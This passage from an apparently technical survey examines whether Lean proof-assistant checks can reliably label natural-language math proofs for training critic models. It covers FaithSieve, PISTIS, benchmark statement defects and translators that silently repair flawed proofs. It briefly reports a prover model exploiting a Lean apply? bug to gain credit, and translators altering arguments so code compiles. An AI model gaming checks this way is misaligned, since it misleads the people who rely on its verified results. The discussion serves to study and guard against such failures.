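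FaithSieve therefore begins by using a model to split each step of the proof into substeps with one inference each. The model is instructed not to correct mistakes and to keep words such as "only", "all" and "unique", because a claim can depend on them. It then arranges the substeps as a tree of proof states. A state consists of the assumptions available at that point and the goal still to prove, and each branch from one state to the next is a local transition. For instance, if the proof treats odd and even m as separate cases, the state gets two successors, one with the extra assumption that m is odd and one with the extra assumption that m is even.

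An olympiad proof in the team's test set has about 16 transitions on average, too many to check them all in Lean. A model therefore gives each one a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system starts from the earliest transition with a score above 0.6 and looks back through up to six before it, since a mistake may become noticeable only when later steps rely on it. Across all the olympiad proofs, this search selected 1,720 of 5,458 transitions as candidates for formal checking. In an audit of 25 flawed proofs, the selected transitions included the first error in 23.

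Each selected transition becomes an obligation, an explicit statement that has to hold if the transition is valid. The kind of transition determines the form of the statement. Four of the ten types are:

| Type | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Derived fact | The new fact follows from the available assumptions. |
| Goal reduction | Proving the new goal is enough to prove the old one. |
| Case split | The cases cover every possibility. |
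| Witness | The proposed object has the required property. |

Some transitions both introduce a fact and change the goal. FaithSieve assigns two obligations to each of these, so that the proof cannot use the fact before the system has checked it. Step 2 of the flawed proof would become a derived fact: if a and b are even, then there is a k with a = 2k and b = 2k.

### Scoring the translation

A model writes the obligation in Lean and revises it until it compiles. A second model call, the semantic checker, then compares the Lean statement with the prose obligation. It ignores whether the claim is true and judges only whether the two match, using the score

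S_faith = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

To compute S_prem, the checker lists the premises of the prose obligation, such as assumptions, variable domains and conditions like positivity, then marks each from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (exactly preserved) and averages the marks. S_conc is the same average for the parts of the conclusion. S_hol is the average of five further marks, for whether the Lean statement captures the same inference, concerns the same objects, keeps the direction of implications, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles, and is nontrivial.

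Suppose the translator turns step 2 into the claim that there are numbers k and m with a = 2k and b = 2m. The premises are intact, so S_prem = 1. The conclusion uses related symbols but makes a different claim, so it scores 0.25 under the marking scheme. If the checker gives 0.5 for the inference, 0.5 for the objects and 1 for each of the other three aspects, S_hol is 0.8. The overall score is √(1 × 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect translation.

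Direction, logical roles and the conclusion must also each meet a minimum score, so a translation that states the converse fails even if it scores well elsewhere. When a translation fails, the checker reports what changed and the translator tries again.

### Passed, refuted or inconclusive

Once a statement has passed the checker, a prover works on it in Lean for up to ten minutes. The prover tries to prove the obligation if the transition looked sound, and tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample if it looked suspicious. The obligation is "passed" if the prover proves it, "refuted" if the prover disproves it, and "inconclusive" if time runs out or the translator never produces a faithful statement. For step 2, a = 2 and b = 4 would refute the obligation. Simple numerical claims skip Lean and go to a calculator program.

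In one of the paper's examples, a solution reaches the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean confirms a proof that a is not 4/3. The paper's prose explanation then gives the correct value as 4/5. This is also wrong, since the equations give a = 8/5, but the error doesn't affect the refutation.

Finally, FaithSieve maps the results back to the original steps and returns the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a language model reaches a verdict from all the evidence collected. A verdict of "correct" is therefore a model's judgement informed by Lean, not a certificate of correctness.

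### Does the formal evidence help?

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university problems in six fields. GPT-4o wrote the proofs without being told to make mistakes, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each flawed proof. The baseline was direct judging, in which the same model that FaithSieve uses, GPT-5.4, reads the proof once and answers.

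| | Direct judging | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: verdict and location both right | 72.29% | 81.43% |
| Olympiad: correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Olympiad: flawed proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University: verdict and location both right | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| University: correct proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| University: flawed proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

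FaithSieve raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more flawed proofs. On the olympiad set, it also correctly located the first error in 13 more proofs. The most common remaining mistake on both sets was correctly judging a proof flawed but giving the wrong location for the first error.

Some of the improvement comes from splitting up the proof, which doesn't require Lean. On the olympiad set, GPT-5.4 scored 73.43% when it reviewed the local transitions in prose, without formal or arithmetic checks, so those checks account for most of its gain. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got most of its gain from the prose review, which raised its score from 53.71% to 71.14%. The full system raised it to 74.00%.

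Formal evidence helped only when the translation was faithful. After the team loosened the faithfulness filter, GPT-5.4's score fell to 70.86%, slightly below direct judging. Asking the model more often did not produce the same improvement either. On the university problems, a vote among five direct judgements and a panel of two critics and an adjudicator both scored 76.0%.

The results are strongest where proofs consist of explicit algebra. FaithSieve was right on all 40 linear algebra problems but only 60% of the 30 convex analysis problems. The proofs also come from a 2024 model, and today's models may make subtler mistakes.

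### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

FaithSieve uses a model's score to decide whether a translation is faithful. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead defines faithfulness for a whole proof through conditions that a program can partly check. Its system, PISTIS, translates proofs from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

Proposition 6 of Book I states that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal too. Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes that sides AB and AC are unequal, with AB the longer, and cuts off from AB a length DB equal to AC. Triangles DBC and ACB are then congruent by Proposition 4, which is absurd because one is part of the other. A Lean proof can instead show in a few lines that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image, so the two sides are equal. This proof is valid but uses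 none of Euclid's argument. Lean's kernel treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it gives no basis for preferring one of these proofs to the other.

PISTIS cuts a prose proof into segments and imposes five conditions. Together, the segments must make up the complete proof. Each segment must make a single assertion. The Lean translation of every assertion and assumption must be faithful. The assertions must appear in the same order in Lean as in the prose. Any proposition that Euclid cites for an assertion must appear in the Lean proof before that assertion. Scripts can check completeness, order and citations, but a human expert or a model has to judge whether each segment makes one assertion and, more importantly, whether the translations are faithful.

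The system then fills in the proof bodies, each left as `sorry`, without altering that structure. When it can't prove a step, it tries to prove the negation or to find a configuration of points that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the claim. It refuted a model-written proof of Proposition 5 this way, by disproving its claim that a certain angle was a right angle.

Many failures are milder. Euclid's "let AB be greater" leaves out the symmetrical case in which AC is greater, but a Lean proof must include an argument for it. Mao and colleagues call such an omission a gap and distinguish it from a refuted step. They found 52 gaps in the three books, including two wrong citations in the English edition. One cites Proposition 9, which bisects an angle, instead of Proposition 10, which bisects a line. They concede that the threshold for counting an omission as a gap is subjective. They also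 argue that complete faithfulness is impossible, since a formal proof has to supply what the prose omits.

In a blinded comparison, reviewers rated how well the formal steps followed Euclid's. PISTIS averaged 4.52, compared with 3.68 for an earlier formalization of Book I. So far the method works only in a formal system for Euclidean geometry, and it starts from theorem statements that are already in Lean.

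### Research papers in two days

Proof search has meanwhile advanced much further than these classroom and textbook examples suggest. Kontorovich's difficulty with even stating theorems formally dates from September 2025. Thirteen months later, the mathematician Scott Armstrong wrote that the formalization of research mathematics had gone from possible to easy within six months. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists results that he and his collaborators had formalized in the preceding two to three weeks. They include:

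| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the equations of fluid flow | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vicol on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on fluid flow | 1–2 days | 87,000 |

His setup needs a server and one or two $200 subscriptions to commercial AI models. One agent plans the project and manages up to twelve others. It builds a map of the proof, with statements as points and implications as arrows. The agents state the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and then freeze these statements, so that no agent can later change one to make it easier to prove.

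These projects aim to establish that a theorem is true, which doesn't require the formal proof to follow a particular text. For the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, Armstrong gave the agents several papers with different proofs and asked them to find the one most convenient to formalize. When agents start from a single paper, freezing its lemmas preserves the outline of the argument but doesn't guarantee that the code beneath each lemma follows the paper's sentences. Someone who wants to label those sentences must first match them to the code. An agent that finds a flawed lemma and works around it also removes an error that a critic should learn to find.

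### What labelling at scale would take

A training set for a critic needs labels on thousands of proofs, without a person checking each one. Cost is the more manageable problem, because a large laboratory could afford to label that many with either FaithSieve or PISTIS. In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per proof, 137 times as many as direct judging. A set the size of LeanPRM's, with 10,634 proofs, would take about 1.3 billion tokens. PISTIS cost about $16 per completed proof, or roughly $166,000 for a set of that size.

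It is harder to get enough verdicts from Lean. To label step 5 as the first error, a system must refute step 5 and have evidence that steps 1 to 4 are sound, and to label a proof as correct, it needs every step to pass. FaithSieve sends Lean fewer than a third of the transitions, so most of a proof that it calls correct is never formally checked. Its final answers are also wrong on nearly one in five olympiad problems, which is too many for ground truth. A labelling pipeline could keep only the proofs in which every relevant obligation passed or was refuted, but that would favour subjects such as algebra, where formalization works well, and the critic would see few examples from other subjects.

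Above all, the pipeline would need a reliable automatic test of faithfulness. ProofBridge needs a trusted statement, LeanSide needs the student, and PISTIS needs an expert or a model to approve the structure. FaithSieve's filter needs none of these, but two experts reviewed 135 of its Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful, and the filter had accepted 13 of those 20.

None of the papers on FaithSieve, LeanTutor, LeanSide, PISTIS or ProofBridge reports training a prose critic on the system's verdicts. Safe comes closest. In that work, Liu and colleagues assigned each step of a solution one of four formal states and trained a very small neural network to score the solution from the sequence of states. Given five Llama 3.1 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the network chose a correct answer 55.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the Math-Shepherd critic and 60.0% for the two combined.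 The formal states thus added information that the prose critic lacked. But the network's training labels came from the known final answers, and its input is Lean's results rather than the prose, so it needs Lean to run on every new solution.

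## If the proof assistant accepts a translation, is the prose proof correct?

The prose proof may still be wrong. When Lean accepts a translation, it has checked that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. This supports labeling the prose "correct" only if the check was genuine, the formal statement means the same thing as the prose theorem, and the formal proof follows the same argument as the prose. Software can test most of the first condition, but a person or a model has to compare meanings to test the other two.

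### Loopholes in the check

The crudest loophole is the placeholder `sorry`, which triggers only a warning in Lean, so a pipeline that checks only for errors will miss it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that later code can then cite the unproved theorem as a fact. A user can also declare any proposition an axiom, and a prover can then "prove" the proposition by citing that axiom. A third loophole is `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code. Anyone who relies on it has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

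Models trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit bugs that nobody knew about. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, which can let through a proof of a false statement, and a post-mortem appeared in August 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions the bug while arguing against both the view that a Lean check guarantees a paper is right and the view that bugs and cheating models make the check worthless. Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. The first two are whether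 the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles.

The second question can take some effort to answer. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, because unknown code can delete files, and ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the result until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

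Lean's reference manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. For everyday work by an honest author, who may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, the check marks in the editor are enough. Malicious code is code meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and the manual treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The stricter checks it describes include printing the axioms that a proof depends on and rechecking the compiled proof. For possibly malicious code, the manual always recommends `comparator`, a tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics such as `native_decide`. Running a second, independently written kernel adds protection against a bug in the first.

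A labelling pipeline can run all these tests automatically. They would have caught the proof in LeanPRM's training set that contains `sorry` and is still labelled correct. New bugs will turn up, but false labels from this source should be rare in a careful pipeline. Answering Buzzard's first question is harder to automate.

### A different theorem

Buzzard illustrates that question with a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

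```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A false statement can't be proved, so this mistake cannot cause a wrong proof to be labeled correct. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds. Its Lean version contains only the inequality, so a solution that gets the equality cases wrong could still pass.

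Contradictory hypotheses are worse, since anything follows from them. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of W. Zero is always a period, so no W satisfied the hypotheses and the proof assistant would have accepted any conclusion. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

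The mistake can also be in a definition that the statement uses, as with the `IsEven` that tested for multiples of three. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which `IsPrime p` means that p is prime and greater than 3. A library can then contain a correct proof that every p satisfying `IsPrime p` leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, even though this is false for the primes 2 and 3.

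To see how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. Their programs search the statements for risky patterns. Many of the risks arise because Lean gives every operation a value: 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. When a program finds a division, for instance, it tries to prove that the denominator cannot be zero and reports the statement if the proof attempt fails.

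The programs reported 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions that might be cut off at zero. Most findings are only warnings, but for 398 the programs also produced a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. About half of these 398 were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The counts do not give an error rate, because the versions share many problems and one statement can trigger several warnings. The programs also cannot detect a well-formed statement about the wrong thing. To catch such statements, the team tried language models on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

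Defective statements can make benchmark scores too low or too high. The team corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Of two provers that had solved none of them, one then solved three and the other solved two. Repairing overly weak statements in the ProofNet benchmark lowered the provers' scores.

### Where the 60.7% comes from

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure: 60.7% of Lean statements that compiled failed a check of their meaning. The figure comes from *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by having models translate thousands of problems into Lean. After compilation, 92.4% of the statements remained. Several general-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then translated each statement back into English and compared it with the original problem. A statement was kept only if every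 model approved it.

The paper describes the result as a reduction of 60.7%, "from 92.4% to 32.7%", but the difference is 59.7. The 32.7 is probably a misprint for 31.7, because the next filter removed another 1.6% and left 30.1%. If so, the models rejected 60.7% of all statements, or about 66% of those that had compiled. No person reviewed these rejections. A rule that lets any one model reject a statement also discards good translations, so the figure measures how strict a group of 2024 models was rather than how many translations were wrong.

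In a later stage of the same project, twelve experts, all at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, read the statements that had compiled, passed all the models' checks and survived a prover's attempt to disprove them. They kept 72.09% and rejected the rest as unfaithful, so more than a quarter were false positives.

Lee and colleagues ran their own tests on 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. With a single attempt, GPT-5 produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises. An agent built on the same model, which read Lean's error messages and tried again, reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the files were faithful, and approved 45.1% of those from single attempts and 51.2% of those from the agent. Retrying more than doubled the share of exercises that compiled but raised the share of files judged faithful by only six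 points. The absolute faithfulness rates are uncertain because the team did not calibrate the judge against experts.

Trying to prove a statement can expose mistakes that a model misses when it only reads. *M2F* (2026), a system for formalizing mathematical texts, led its developers to an inconsistent statement in a benchmark of advanced algebra that GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had not flagged. But failed proof attempts reveal only statements that are false or too strong. A statement that is too weak won't be caught this way because it is easy to prove.

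### Statements in recent large projects

The translators in those studies date mostly from 2025, and more recent projects have had mixed results. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had checked faithfulness mainly with AI systems. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts how Lean experts soon disputed the result. One expert examined a book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

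OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so this is not evidence of mistranslation. But if a pipeline labelled each paper "correct" because its code compiled, the code would not support that label for those 38 papers.

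People have compared the prose with the evidence more closely for an earlier release, the ten major results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. According to the company, a model produced the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments that cover all ten chapters. Some assessors worked through constants and lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the proof or whether it matched the Lean statement.

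The assessments ended with no confirmed substantive error in a main result. One assessor of Chapter 8, on a volume inequality in geometry, found some analytic passages too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision. An assessor of Chapter 6 reported an error but later withdrew it. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the manuscript.

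The audit's results are encouraging for these proofs, but they do not measure how often Lean statements differ from prose ones. Its 18 documents are not 18 independent verifications, and Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they organized the project and wrote some of the assessments. The mistake in Chapter 6 also matters for automated labelling, because any pipeline that starts from PDFs can alter a proof before translation.

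### A different proof

Even a perfect translation of the statement does not establish the third condition. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. In their deliberately wrong prose proof, the roots are −1, with multiplicity two, and 1, with multiplicity one, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is nonnegative because both factors are.

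The claimed factorization swaps the multiplicities. At x = 0 it gives −1, but the polynomial equals 1. The second claim is also false, since x − 1 is negative at x = 0. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the theorem follows immediately from it.

They gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write this argument in Lean as code that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the correct multiplicities. One way to write such a proof is:

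```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have (x − 1) * (x + 1)^2 on the right of the second line. The tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, would fail there, locating the first error. Moving one exponent removes the error from the formal version but not from the prose. A pipeline that relied on the compiler would miss this silent repair and label the false factorization correct.

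In their second example, the prose proof is sound. The theorem is that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for any real symmetric matrix A, where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with its eigenvalues λᵢ on the diagonal. The trace of A² does not depend on the basis, so it equals the sum of the λᵢ², which cannot be negative.

GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof writes the trace of A² as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ and uses symmetry to turn each product into aᵢⱼ², without changing the basis. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), this gives a² + 2b² + c², which is nonnegative. The label "correct" would be true of the prose proof, but only by luck. Lean did not check the prose proof's steps about eigenvalues and changes of basis, so it would have missed a mistake in them.

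Both results follow from the way people usually run such translations. The model revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and any valid proof ends the loop. If the prose proof contains a false step, a translation that keeps the step and tries to prove it cannot compile. The loop can then end successfully only if the model departs from the text. A model that is better at finding proofs will succeed this way more often.

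### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

The same thing happens in research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper along with the Lean code.

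Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. One lemma concerns an operator N that differentiates a function on a two-dimensional torus along a fixed direction. The lemma says how smooth F must be to control its inverse image N⁻¹F. For every m, the paper and the closest Lean theorems give these bounds, the second in the paper's notation:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ with m derivatives ≤ C × ‖F‖ with m + 4 derivatives
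- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ with m derivatives ≤ K × ‖F‖ with m + 5 derivatives

The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Taking m derivatives multiplies the term at frequency k by about |k|^m, and inverting N multiplies it by at most about |k|. If F has m + 4 controlled derivatives, its coefficients shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). The resulting terms are about 1/|k|³ in size, and their sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which also have a finite sum but require one more derivative of F.

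The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, since it requires more smoothness. This doesn't affect the main result, which Lean has proved with the weaker bound. The comparison also doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is wrong, because the series with exponent 3 does converge. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. They say that the Lean code they examined doesn't verify the paper's lemma, so the lemma has no label in a critic's training set.

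In the second comparison, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both bound and method. The paper estimates the effect of pressure by citing a known theorem about functions whose 3/2 power is integrable. The Lean proof avoids that theorem and works with square-integrable functions, where the corresponding fact is easier to prove. This adds an extra quantity to the bound, so the paper's version does not follow from the Lean one. Replacing a cited theorem with something easier to formalize makes sense if the aim is a verified result, and agents will probably do it often.

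GPT-6 Astra helped find both mismatches, each in under four minutes. Current models can evidently notice some unfaithful translations when asked about a particular passage. But the prompts named the lemma or bound and said there was reason for concern, so the examples do not show how reliably a model would find mismatches in a whole paper or how many false alarms it would raise.

### How often translators repair a proof

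Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured silent repair by making 2,637 small edits to theorems and proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from MATH-500. Some edits changed a number, some reversed a symbol such as + or ≤, and some deleted the justification of a step but kept its conclusion. Seven systems then translated the edited texts. A model judged whether each translation kept the edit or restored the original, and the team excluded translations where neither was clear.

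The table gives the share of the remaining translations that kept an edit made in the proof, on miniF2F. All the others reverted it.

| Translator | Number changed | Symbol changed | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
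| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

The first four models are provers that the team prompted to translate, and Gemini is a general model. All five undid more than nine in ten of the typical number and symbol edits. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were built to translate proofs, did better but still undid most of them. For example, one proof originally had a step rewriting 4 as 2². The edit changed 2² to 5², but ProofBridge still wrote 2² in its Lean code.

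The deletions are harder to interpret because prose proofs routinely leave out small steps, and a translator has to supply some of them. Gui and colleagues counted a translation as reverted even if it filled the gap with one short tactic, and a reasonable critic might not object to every such gap. The best score in that column is also misleading, since about two thirds of the smallest model's "faithful" translations had an empty proof.

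These percentages include translations that did not compile, and only those that compile could produce a false "correct", so they are not rates of false labels. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairing errors, and most of the models are small. A pipeline can make such repairs less likely. LeanSide states each step with `sorry` as its proof, so that a false step can still compile, and it changed the meaning of only about 19% of incorrect steps. The two studies used different models and texts, but separating the claim from its proof probably explains part of the difference. FaithSieve's faithfulness score is a further safeguard.

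### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can be perfectly faithful on every text. Their theorem concerns definitions that may fail to define anything. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables and picks one, p. It defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n* + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

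The identity holds for every number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n* does not exist and the remark refers to nothing. A faithful translator would have to leave the remark untranslated in that case, so it would have to determine whether n* exists.

For k of at least 9, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial, even with an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops on a given input). The proof uses a classical result that for any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program stops on input n. So n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. With the oracle, an algorithm could test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there was one, but if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. Definitions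 with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

Running Lean does not remove the difficulty. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so n* does not exist. But a translator can define n* with `sInf`, a Lean library function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n* is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

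The theorem implies little about ordinary texts. It rules out a single method that always answers and is right about every polynomial, but particular polynomials, such as x₁ + x₂ − n, can be easy. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. A translator may also give no answer in uncertain cases, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would have to. A labelling pipeline can drop those texts, though this makes the training set less representative.

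A translator can also formalize such a definition without first deciding whether it works. Lean's library has a second function, `Nat.find`, that requires a proof that a suitable number exists. Using it turns the hidden assumption into an explicit claim, and a critic should object if the author has not justified that claim. The silent repairs described above have a different cause from the undecidable cases. The factorization of a cubic is easy to check, but the model changed it because the task rewarded code that compiled.

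### What a false positive teaches a critic

Even a modest rate of silent repair can make many "correct" labels wrong if most of the prose proofs are flawed. Suppose a pipeline gets Lean to accept 80% of sound proofs and silently repairs 20% of flawed ones. If half of the prose proofs are sound, one in five "correct" labels is wrong. If only one in ten is sound, as may happen on very hard problems, Lean accepts 8 sound proofs and 18 flawed ones out of every 100, so 69% of the "correct" labels are wrong.

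Training then penalizes the critic for finding a real error. Under LeanPRM's reward, a response to a proof labelled correct earns 1 for accepting every step and 0 for flagging any step and rejecting the proof. Suppose the wrong factorization is labelled correct, and six of the critic's eight responses miss the error while two find it. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the responses that miss the error get an advantage of +0.58 and those that find it get −1.73. If only one response finds the error, its advantage is −2.65, so training discourages a correct objection more strongly when fewer responses make it.

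Random mistakes in the labels would partly cancel out over many proofs, but silent repairs always bias the labels toward accepting flawed proofs. If the formal statement is faithful and the check is genuine, a translator can repair only proofs of true theorems. It will most easily repair local slips, such as a misplaced exponent or a wrong constant, because a small change makes the argument valid. A critic trained on these labels learns to accept a flawed argument when its conclusion is true and the correction is easy. Formal statements that are too weak similarly lead to the critic being rewarded for accepting a proof that leaves part of the theorem unproved.

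FoVer's critic trains on the formal text, so silent repair doesn't affect it. LeanPRM's positive labels are only as reliable as the second model call that compares the prose with the code.

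## If the proof assistant rejects a step, is the step wrong?

A rejected step is often mathematically correct. The rejection means only that one piece of code failed to establish one claim in one version of the software. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example from LeanPRM's pool of proofs before filtering. The theorem is that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The proof writes n = dk, and step 3 correctly applies the general fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, with x = 2^d, y = 1 and m = k. But the Lean line named the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept, so compilation failed there and steps 3, 4 and 5 were all labeled "incorrect".

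### Why Lean rejects sound steps

A proof assistant can reject a correct step for several reasons. The code may misname a lemma, contain a syntax error such as an unmatched bracket, or apply a lemma whose hypotheses differ slightly from the available facts. An automatic tactic may fail to prove a true claim. The step may also be too large, because a single inference for a human reader can require a dozen in Lean.

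Sometimes Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks the necessary mathematics. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, 23 of which have no Lean statement because of gaps in Mathlib. Some candidate problems about curved spaces needed the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which Mathlib did not have.

How often sound steps fail depends heavily on how well the model writes Lean. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 algebra problems at honours or graduate level. Experts judged 71 of DeepSeek-R1's 100 prose proofs correct, yet none of its Lean proofs compiled, even with 64 attempts per problem. A pipeline that labelled each prose proof by whether its Lean version compiled would have marked all 100 incorrect, 71 of them wrongly. In those 71 cases, the Lean code never departed from the prose argument, but 70 cited nonexistent library results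 or misused real ones, and 70 misused Lean's syntax, types or proof structure.

LeanSide, the Berkeley system for checking students' proofs, did much better on its one linear algebra course. Guo and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected 40 (about 4%) of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully. Some of these steps followed an unusual strategy that the system's small lemma library did not cover. In others, the student had left out information. For example, if a student writes P = UΣV without giving the sizes of the matrices, the translator may treat them as real numbers.

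Even a 4% error rate makes rejections unreliable, because most steps in student proofs are correct. LeanSide had only 95 faithfully translated incorrect steps to reject, so about 30% of its rejections were of correct steps. A single false rejection also makes a whole proof count as wrong, and LeanSide reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs. If errors were independent, a 4% rate would produce at least one false rejection in about 43% of correct proofs with fourteen steps, the average length in LeanPRM.

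A failed proof is evidence that a step is wrong only if the prover would probably have proved the step had it been sound. If 20 of every 100 steps are wrong and the prover can prove 80% of the sound ones, it fails on the 20 wrong steps and 16 sound ones, so 56% of the failed steps are wrong. If it can prove 98% of the sound steps, that figure rises to 93%. DeepSeek-R1 proved nothing on these problems, so its failures were no evidence of whether the prose was right.

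This difficulty arises only when the label is for a natural-language sentence. Kim and Yun reward models for writing Lean, so a tactic that Lean rejects has failed, even if the idea behind it is good.

### Unproved and refuted

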